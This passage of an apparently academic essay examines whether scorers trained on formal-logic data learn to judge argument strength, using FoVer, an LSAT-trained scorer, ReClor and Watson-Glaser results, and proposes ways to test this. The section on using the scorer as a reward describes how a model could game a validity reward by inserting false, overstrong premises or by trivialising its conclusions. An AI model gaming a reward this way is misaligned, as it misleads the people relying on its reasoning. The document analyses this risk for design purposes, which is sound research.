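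The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on these labels. To test each scorer, they had the original model write seven solutions to each problem, and the scorer picked the solution whose worst step scored highest. They compared each trained scorer with the same model used as a scorer without the training. The table shows the six tests that involve logic, language inference or general knowledge.

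| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 58.6% | 60.1% | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| LogicNLI | 39.2% | 41.2% | 44.4% | 49.6% |
| ANLI | 26.4% | 30.0% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
| HANS | 69.2% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Temporal sequences | 90.4% | 97.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |

The other six are four sets of mathematics problems and two puzzles, about tracking shuffled objects and sorting words. None of the twelve is ReClor, LogiQA or the LSAT. The first four tests in the table come closest, because a model has to say whether a hypothesis follows from a text. They resemble the exams' "must be true" questions, except that the model judges a single conclusion instead of choosing among several options. In the temporal sequences test, a model works out when someone was free to go to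 an event from where witnesses saw that person during the day, which also has one definite answer. No test in the set includes questions about which fact would weaken an argument or what is wrong with one.

On the four inference tests, the Llama-based scorer gained 4.8 points on average and the Qwen-based scorer gained 1.2. Only Llama's gain on HANS was statistically significant. HANS contains hypotheses that repeat most of the premise's words without following from it, so it is a good test of whether a scorer has learned to recognize more than similar wording.

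Even this gain may come partly from practice at scoring. The researchers also tested two existing scorers based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on ordinary mathematics problems. Their training labels were based on how often continuations of a solution reached the known answer, with no formal labels. On HANS, the solutions they picked were right 5.2 and 8.4 percentage points more often than the untrained scorer's picks, so labels on deductive arguments aren't the only kind that helps. FoVer's gain was 12 points. Llama did slightly better on HANS when trained on only the theorem-proving half of FoVer's data than on only the logic half (76.8% against 75.2%).

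The paper attributes the transfer partly to the form of a scorer's output. Training a generator to write symbolic proofs can change how it behaves on other tasks, but a scorer outputs "correct" or "incorrect" whatever the subject, so training changes its behaviour less. This is a reason to expect scorers to transfer more easily than generators, though it doesn't explain what they transfer. *VeriBound* (2026) notes that the FoVer paper contains no theoretical analysis of its cross-task results.

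One example suggests that formal labels can also make a scorer too strict. A step in a solution to a mathematics problem rounds 5.444… to 5.44, which is harmless because the answer has to be a whole number. The untrained scorer gave the step 1.00 and the trained one gave it 0.68. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Findings of the ACL, July 2026) warns that formal labels may lead scorers to mark down steps that are acceptable but not strictly precise.

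This tendency could do more harm on an exam question. A good solution to the headlights item has to include a step such as "careful drivers probably have fewer collisions anyway". That step is reasonable but doesn't strictly follow from the passage, and a wrong solution might contain no step that looks as weakly supported. Because a solution gets the score of its worst step, one such penalty could determine which answer the scorer picks. The paper reports no results on such questions, so it is unknown whether FoVer's scorers would do this.

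### A scorer trained on LSAT explanations

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) trained a scorer on the exam itself. Ku took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, had it work through 209 questions from two old LSATs, and graded its reasoning against LSAC's official explanations. For each of the five options, the reasoning earned one point for correctly judging the option right or wrong and another for giving the same underlying reason as LSAC. Ku divided the total by ten to get a label, then trained the same model to predict it.

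These labels measure agreement with the official explanations. A response can earn full marks for reasoning that an option is the best available explanation, even though the option doesn't follow deductively from the passage. A scorer trained on these labels can therefore learn about argument strength directly, without transfer from deductive validity.

Ku then tested the scorer on the LSAT from April 2025, which was released after the training data for all the models ended. For each question, the 7B model wrote five solutions and the scorer picked one.

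| Method | Logical Reasoning (50 questions) | Reading Comprehension (27 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Most common answer of five | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Scorer's choice of five | 62.0% | 66.7% |

In Logical Reasoning, the scorer's choice was right on 31 questions and the first solution was right on 26. Across both sections, the scorer got 49 questions right and the majority vote got 43. Ku counts nine questions that only the scorer got right, so the vote must have got three right that the scorer missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. Ku calls the experiment a pilot and its results preliminary.

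What the scorer learned is also uncertain. In the nine questions where it beat the vote, it tended to choose solutions that went through the options more carefully, as the official explanations do. An option that the reasoning didn't mention earned no points in training, so the scorer may have learned to score thorough solutions higher. Thoroughness is probably correlated with better answers, but a scorer could detect it without judging the strength of any argument.

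Much larger models had little room to improve with such help. Five of the six that Ku tested got between 94% and 100% of the Logical Reasoning questions right, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, got 92%. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions on the test correctly. On 633 Logical Reasoning questions from ten older tests, the six scored between 92.9% and 99.1%. The study's two small models, which write out reasoning in the same style, got 54% and 46% on the new test.

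Much of the large models' ability did not depend on written reasoning, which Ku could switch off for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Without it, GPT-5's score on the older Logical Reasoning questions fell from about 99% to 95%, and Claude's fell from about 98% to 94%. Claude's score on Reading Comprehension hardly changed.

These scores show that language models can answer questions about argument strength, but not that they learned to do so from formal logic. Large models train on a great deal of ordinary text in which people give reasons and raise objections, and probably on exam preparation material too. Scores this close to 100% also leave almost no room to measure improvement from extra training, so a transfer experiment needs a weaker model or harder questions.

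### Results by question type

Recent work on formal rewards has mostly moved away from the exam format. *VeriLogic* (November 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train generators on reasoning that a program can verify. Averaged over six logic tests, it beat the strongest competing method by 1.8 points with Qwen3-8B, 6.4 with Qwen3-4B and 5.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. During testing, its models could use feedback to repair a failed proof up to three times. All six tests use the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", which suit deduction but cannot answer a question like "which of these would most weaken the argument?"

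None of these studies reports how training on formal logic changed accuracy on each type of exam question. Betz and colleagues and Morishita and colleagues give one score per exam set, and Ku gives separate scores only for Logical Reasoning and Reading Comprehension. The closest result is the ALBERT one discussed earlier, where accuracy rose on implication questions and fell on weakening questions. But ALBERT had trained on ReClor, and the extra logic came from ReClor's passages, so the result doesn't show transfer from a separate corpus.

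A breakdown by question type would be useful even for a gain as small as Morishita and colleagues' 2.6 points on ReClor. A test set of 1,000 questions with ReClor's usual mix has 76 implication or sufficient assumption questions. If the whole gain came from these, accuracy on them would double, a rise too large to attribute to chance. If the gain were spread evenly, the 207 strengthening and weakening questions would contribute about five more correct answers. The standard error on those questions is about 3 percentage points, so a rise that small would be indistinguishable from chance.

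So ReClor could easily show a gain confined to deduction, but not a small improvement in judging strength. To detect an improvement in judging strength, researchers would need several times as many questions about strength, or a training method with a much larger effect. They would also need to run a formally trained scorer on those questions. FoVer's scorers and Ku's both choose among solutions written by models of about the same size, so comparing the two on the same LSAT questions would be fairly easy.

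## What failure on the exam questions would show

Suppose a scorer trained on a formal-logic corpus picks the right option on 29% of ReClor's test questions. It is tempting to reason like this:

1. A scorer that had learned validity would do well on tests of validity.
2. ReClor's questions are tests of validity.
3. The scorer did badly on them.
4. So the scorer has not learned validity.

This argument is deductively valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find fault with a premise. The second premise is false for most of the questions, and the other two need qualifying.

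### The three premises

The first premise holds only if nothing else goes wrong. A scorer that reliably recognises valid arguments in the plain sentences of its corpus could still misjudge a passage full of "unless" and "otherwise". The answer key could also contain mistakes. So having learned validity is a good reason to expect a high score, but it doesn't guarantee one.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what the score is compared with. A score of 29% would be terrible for a law school applicant, but someone who judged validity perfectly would get only about 31%.

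The second premise is plausible mainly because of what people call the questions. In psychology, a test has construct validity, which is unrelated to deductive validity, if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language model benchmarks and separates several parts of it. A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the right thing, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of that thing. Only the implication and sufficient assumption questions, 7.6% of ReClor's test set, are about entailment throughout, but ReClor looks like a test of deduction because its questions are labelled "logical reasoning" and its passages are full of conditionals.

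Restricting the argument to those 76 questions would repair it and make the test more sensitive. Suppose the scorer gets 60% of them right and guesses on the other 924. Its overall score will be about 27.7%, only two standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, and an experimenter could easily take that for failure. On the 76 questions alone, 60% is seven standard errors above chance. A low score on those questions would be a real reason to think that the scorer hadn't learned validity, although further information could still defeat that reason.

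### When knowing logic costs marks

People can have the same trouble as the scorer. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal is a multiple-choice test that employers use for hiring and promotion. In *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test*, Possin (2014) argues that learning more logic could well lower someone's score.

The main reason is that the directions mix two standards. In the first section, candidates mark a conclusion "true" if it "properly follows beyond a reasonable doubt" from the facts. To a logician, "follows" suggests entailment. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is a courtroom standard, which strong evidence can meet without entailing the conclusion. The section is meant to use the courtroom standard, but a candidate who has just taken a logic course might require entailment.

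In one item, a court fines Mr Brown $500 for keeping his pool hall open after 1 a.m., the sixth time in a month that he has faced this charge and admitted it. The official answer is "probably true" for the inference that Brown sometimes gains by staying open despite the fine. Norris and Ennis, the experts who criticized necessary assumption questions, objected that the data are insufficient because other explanations are possible. Possin replies that an imaginable explanation isn't necessarily plausible. A perfect judge of validity would agree with Norris and Ennis and be marked wrong.

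Possin accuses the test's writers of the same mistake. In one question, two hundred young teenagers give up a weekend to discuss race relations and world peace, topics they chose themselves. The official answer is that it is only "probably true" that they were keener on social problems than most people their age, since some may have just wanted a weekend away. Possin would mark it "true", arguing that a mere possibility isn't a reasonable doubt. That seems too generous, because wanting a weekend away is an ordinary motive for a teenager. Knowing more logic wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about how strong the argument is.

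A strict logician can even lose marks in the section on deduction. In one item, all members of an orchestra enjoy playing classical music and all of them spend long hours practising. The official answer is that some musicians who practise for long hours enjoy classical music. This doesn't follow in modern predicate logic, where a statement about all members of an orchestra is true even if the orchestra has no members. Possin thinks candidates should charitably assume that the orchestra has some, and that the directions should say so. The official answer to another item is wrong. A school system has 52 classes of 10 to 40 pupils each, and the answer given is that there must be at least 550 pupils, when the minimum is 520.

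Possin bases his case on a close reading of the questions. He has no scores from people before and after a logic course, so he shows how knowing logic could make people lose marks, but not how often this happens. People can also adjust once they work out which standard the test uses, whereas a scorer trained only on validity can apply only that standard.

### Other explanations of a low score

A low score on the exam questions could have at least six causes, and only some of them would mean that the test-taker had failed to learn validity.

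**The scorer learned validity but not strength.** In this case the training worked, and the scorer does well on entailment questions but performs near chance on the rest.

**It learned surface features of the generated data.** High accuracy on new items from the same program doesn't rule this out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a statement follows from simple facts and if–then rules. They generated the problems with two programs. One picked the facts and rules at random, then worked out what followed. The other first set which statements would be true, then picked facts and rules to match. Both programs could produce every possible problem, and both used the same rules of logic.

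On the hardest problems, which needed six steps, BERT trained on the first program's output got 95.5% right on new problems from that program but only 57.3% on problems from the second. When trained on the second program's output, it got at least 99% right on problems from that program at every depth, but only 53% on two-step problems from the first. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every such problem of up to ten steps, which shows that the failures weren't caused by a lack of capacity.

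One cue BERT could use was the number of rules. Deduction is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, so a statement is more likely to follow when a problem contains more rules. Better data collection won't easily get rid of this cue, because it comes from monotonicity itself. BERT is an old model, and newer ones may learn more from the same data, but anyone who trains a validity scorer can easily run the check.

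**The scorer may misread ordinary language.** It may have learned that C follows from B and "if B, then C", but not recognise the same pattern when a psychologist calls one skill "essential for" another. To guard against this, Morishita and colleagues wrote dozens of templates for each formula, including "F leads to G" and "F results in G" as well as "if F, then G". When they cut these to one per formula, their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on the logic tests stayed at 52.2%. Perhaps a model already trained on a great deal of English doesn't need the variety, in which case misreading is an unlikely explanation for failure in models of that size or larger.

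**The scorer lacks background knowledge or doesn't use it.** The official answer about the Quebec Bridge follows only if the reader adds that the builders were using the old rules of thumb. A scorer that uses only the passage will miss it. Background knowledge can also cause errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms that combine every logical form with both true and false conclusions. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning first, it accepted all the valid syllogisms with true conclusions but only 61% of the valid ones with false conclusions.

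**The model ignores the question.** A scorer that always favours the option that best supports the conclusion will choose strengtheners even when the task is to weaken it. Under option insertion this would be the experimenter's mistake, but models that are given the question can also ignore it. In 2020, Yu and colleagues found that a large version of RoBERTa, another early model, scored 43.2% on ReClor when given only the options and 45.8% when also given the question. Adding the passage raised the score to 55.6%.

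**The answer key is wrong.** Yu and colleagues put the best possible score at 100% because they regard ReClor as free of ambiguous questions. Exam boards check their keys carefully, so wrong keys should explain only a few errors. But keys can also be based on different definitions of validity. The two valid syllogisms that Bertolazzi and colleagues give as examples have the same form as the orchestra argument: all labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines. A program that follows modern predicate logic would label this invalid without an added premise that labradors exist. A scorer trained on one convention and tested on the other would get such items wrong, however well it had learned the first.

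| Explanation | Entailment questions | Other questions | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned validity, not strength | High | Near chance | Score each question type separately |
| Learned surface features | Low | Near chance | Generate formal problems in a different way; accuracy should fall |
| Misreads ordinary language | Low | Near chance | Rewrite the passages in the corpus's plain sentences; accuracy should rise |
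| Lacks background knowledge | High only if the passage states everything | Near chance | Add the missing facts as premises; accuracy should rise |
| Ignores the question | Depends on the method | Below chance on weakening | Change only the question; the choice should stay the same |
| Faulty key | A few errors | A few errors | Ask experts to answer the missed questions without the key |

The near-perfect exam scores of the models Ku tested help narrow this list, because they show that a strong language model can read the passages and has enough knowledge to answer. If a scorer built from such a model fails on questions that the model answers correctly when asked directly, then misreading and missing knowledge are poor explanations for the failure, unless training the scorer damaged the model.

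### A test that would separate them

The first step is to report results by question type and treat the implication and sufficient assumption questions as the fair test of validity. An experimenter should check these questions by hand before using them, because some official answers, like the one about the Quebec Bridge, aren't strictly entailed. ReClor has 76 of these questions, which is enough to detect a scorer that is much better than chance. More would be useful, and old LSATs contain many.

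Exam questions differ in topic, length and wording, so a difference in results between two types of question could have many causes. Using matched versions of a single argument avoids this problem. For example, one version of the headlights argument is that drivers who choose to always use their headlights have fewer collisions than other drivers, so always using headlights prevents collisions. An experimenter can score this argument as it stands and then with each of four extra premises.

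| Extra premise | Judges only validity | Tracks strength | Tracks resemblance to valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Middling | Middling |
| Sufficient assumption: if drivers who choose a habit have fewer collisions than others, the habit prevents collisions. | High | High | High |
| Reversed conditional: if a habit prevents collisions, drivers who choose it have fewer collisions than others. | Low | Middling or slightly higher | High |
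| Strengthener: drivers who took up the habit had fewer collisions afterwards than before. | Low | Higher than with no extra premise | Middling |
| Weakener: only very careful drivers choose the habit. | Low | Lower than with no extra premise | Middling |

The sufficient assumption and the reversed conditional use almost the same words, but only the first makes the argument valid. A scorer that rates them equally has not learned to detect validity, at least for arguments in ordinary English. The strengthener and the weakener both leave the argument invalid, so a scorer that separates them must be responding to something besides validity.

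One argument is too few to show much, but with a hundred the experimenter can count how often the scorer rates the sufficient assumption above the reversed conditional. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A second set of versions could replace "headlights" and "collisions" with invented words. If the scorer does better on these, its knowledge of driving was interfering with its judgments of validity. This is quite possible, because the sufficient assumption here is plainly false.

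A further check is to compare several scorers trained on different amounts or kinds of formal data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the principle with mathematics tests. If scores on one mathematics test correlate no more strongly with scores on another than with scores on a geography quiz, the tests may be measuring only general benchmark performance. Likewise, scorers' results on freshly generated formal problems should correlate strongly with their results on the exams' entailment questions, and much less strongly with their results on weakening questions. If all three sets of results rise and fall together, the entailment questions aren't measuring validity in particular.

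### What a high score would show

A high score needs the same scrutiny as a low one. A scorer that gets 70% on ReClor can't be doing so by judging validity alone, since most of the questions aren't about validity. It could have learned to judge argument strength from its formal training, but the underlying model may already have been able to do that. The natural comparison is with the same model used as a scorer before the training.

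A high score can also come from the wording of the options. To find the questions where it might, Yu and colleagues trained each of their five options-only models four times, with different random seeds. If at least one of the models got a question right all four times, they called it EASY. That gave 440 EASY questions and left 560 HARD ones. Guessing right four times in a row has a probability of only 0.39%, so luck accounts for few of the 440. These were the results in 2020:

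| | EASY | HARD | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, options only | 69.5% | 22.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT | 73.0% | 23.8% | 45.4% |
| RoBERTa | 75.5% | 40.0% | 55.6% |
| RoBERTa, first trained on school reading tests | 78.9% | 54.3% | 65.1% |
| Graduate students | 57.1% | 67.2% | 63.0% |

The original GPT was given the whole question but did no better than chance on the HARD set, so it beat chance overall only because of the EASY questions. The last version of RoBERTa beat the students overall but was well behind them on the HARD questions. The students scored lower on EASY than on HARD, but this is probably noise. Ten students answered ten questions each, and their percentages fit 24 right out of 42 on EASY and 39 out of 58 on HARD, a difference of about one standard error.

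These scores are out of date, but the split is still useful. A scorer that has never trained on exam questions can't have learned from them how right and wrong options differ, so it should do about equally well on both sets. A large advantage on EASY would suggest that it responds to the wording of the options. The HARD set isn't quite neutral, though. The selection removed many of the questions where the wording of the options points to the right answer and kept those where it points to a wrong one, so models that see only the options tend to score slightly below 25%.

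Memorisation is a newer worry. ReClor's questions come from public sources, so any recent model may have been trained on the questions and answers. Ku compared results on ten older LSATs, which could have been in the models' training data, with results on one that LSAC released after that data ended. The two scores differed by less than three percentage points for each of the six large models. Three did better on the new test and three did worse, so memorisation can't explain their high scores. Shuffling the answer options changed their accuracy on the older tests by at most 0.3 points. That rules out memorised answer letters, but shuffling wouldn't detect a model that had memorised the text of the correct options.

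The models could still have learned how LSAT questions usually work from preparation books, as human candidates do, and this knowledge may not help them with other arguments. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2026) tested language models on seven tasks in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, such as finding the arguments in a text and writing rebuttals, using research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. Even frontier models that were strong at general reasoning struggled with these tasks.

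### Using the scorer as a reward

The stakes rise when developers use a scorer's output as a reward, because the model in training learns to write whatever scores highly. Suppose a website goes down two minutes after an update and recovers as soon as engineers reverse the update. A model concludes that the update caused the outage. This is a strong argument, but an invalid one, since the timing could be a coincidence. A scorer that judges only validity gives it a low score, and the model can raise that score in two ways without finding any more evidence:

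- It can add an overstrong premise, such as "Any change that comes just before an outage is its cause." The argument is now valid, but the premise is false. (The bare conditional "if these things happened, the update caused the outage" would work too.)
- It can weaken the conclusion to something the premises already contain, such as "The site went down after the update." This is valid but useless to the engineers.

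A model rewarded only for validity would learn to confidently state false generalisations or to avoid saying anything useful. No experiment has yet trained a model this way and measured these effects on everyday arguments, but there is related evidence.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 short arguments of ten kinds, including some where formal logic and everyday judgment disagree. For example, "You are obliged to tell the truth, so you are obliged to tell the truth or lie" is valid in standard logics of obligation, but most people would reject it. Conversely, people generally accept "You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake", which is invalid in those logics. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, were nearly perfect where the two standards agree. Where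 the standards disagree, reasoning models tended to follow formal logic, while ordinary models that wrote out their steps were often closer to everyday judgment.

Ozeki and colleagues call this a formalist bias, and measure it as the share of disputed items on which a model follows formal logic minus the share on which it follows everyday judgment. Their instructions got models to follow formal logic more fully than everyday judgment. When told to use strict formal logic, all but one model scored close to the maximum of 1. When asked for everyday interpretation, no model scored below about −0.65, and two reasoning models stayed near 0.

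In the first set of results, the models may have correctly answered a strict question, because they were asked whether one statement "follows from" another, a phrase that Possin says misleads logicians. That doesn't explain why their answers stayed so strict when they were asked what people would naturally infer. However, the disputed items depend on the meaning of words like "or" and "may", not on the strength of evidence. The everyday labels also come from the literature on logic and language, and Ozeki and colleagues say these labels still need to be checked against many people's judgments. Their results therefore support the worry about a validity reward only indirectly.

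### A narrow scorer, and a second one for strength

A validity scorer could still be valuable, even if it is useless on the website argument, provided that its makers state what it covers. Plenty of reasoning is supposed to be deductive, including mathematical proofs, the application of tax rules and any step that a writer introduces with "it must be that", and the scorer could catch errors there. Its makers could have the model mark each step as "proved" or "supported by evidence", and send only the "proved" steps to the scorer. The model could then avoid the check by marking every step "supported by evidence", so those steps need a check of their own.

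That is one argument for training a separate strength scorer. Another is that if a single low score could mean either "invalid" or "weak", a developer can't tell whether the model made a logical error or had too little evidence.

Labels for such a scorer could come from people, but language models still don't reproduce people's ratings reliably. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two models with human ratings of argument quality on 15,000 pairs of arguments. When the researchers presented each pair in both orders, the smaller model did not pick the same argument both times on 33.5% of the pairs, and the larger on 10.7%. Where the smaller model was consistent, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time. Quality also includes how persuasively someone writes, so even perfect agreement wouldn't amount to judging strength.

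Labels could also come from a program. Deveci and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B with ArgGYM's automatic checks of defeasible reasoning as the reward, and the share of new problems it fully solved rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from problems where the model has to change a set of arguments to get a required result, such as defeating a claim (24.4% to 80.0%). On problems that require analysing arguments as they stand, which are closer to what a scorer does, the share rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. On δ-NLI, the dataset of everyday strengtheners and weakeners, the model gained two points, partly because it gave a readable answer more often. On a test of revising conclusions given new evidence, it almost never revised them, before or after the training. Training with automatic checks can thus improve some defeasible reasoning, but the gains carry over only partly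 to ordinary language, as they do with deduction.

A model can earn full marks from a strength scorer, as well as from a validity scorer, by adding an overstrong premise. If strength is the probability of the conclusion given the premises, then adding "Any change that comes just before an outage is its cause" raises the argument's strength to 1. Developers can prevent this by fixing the premises in advance, so that both scorers count only what the website's logs record and treat anything the model adds as a further claim that needs support.
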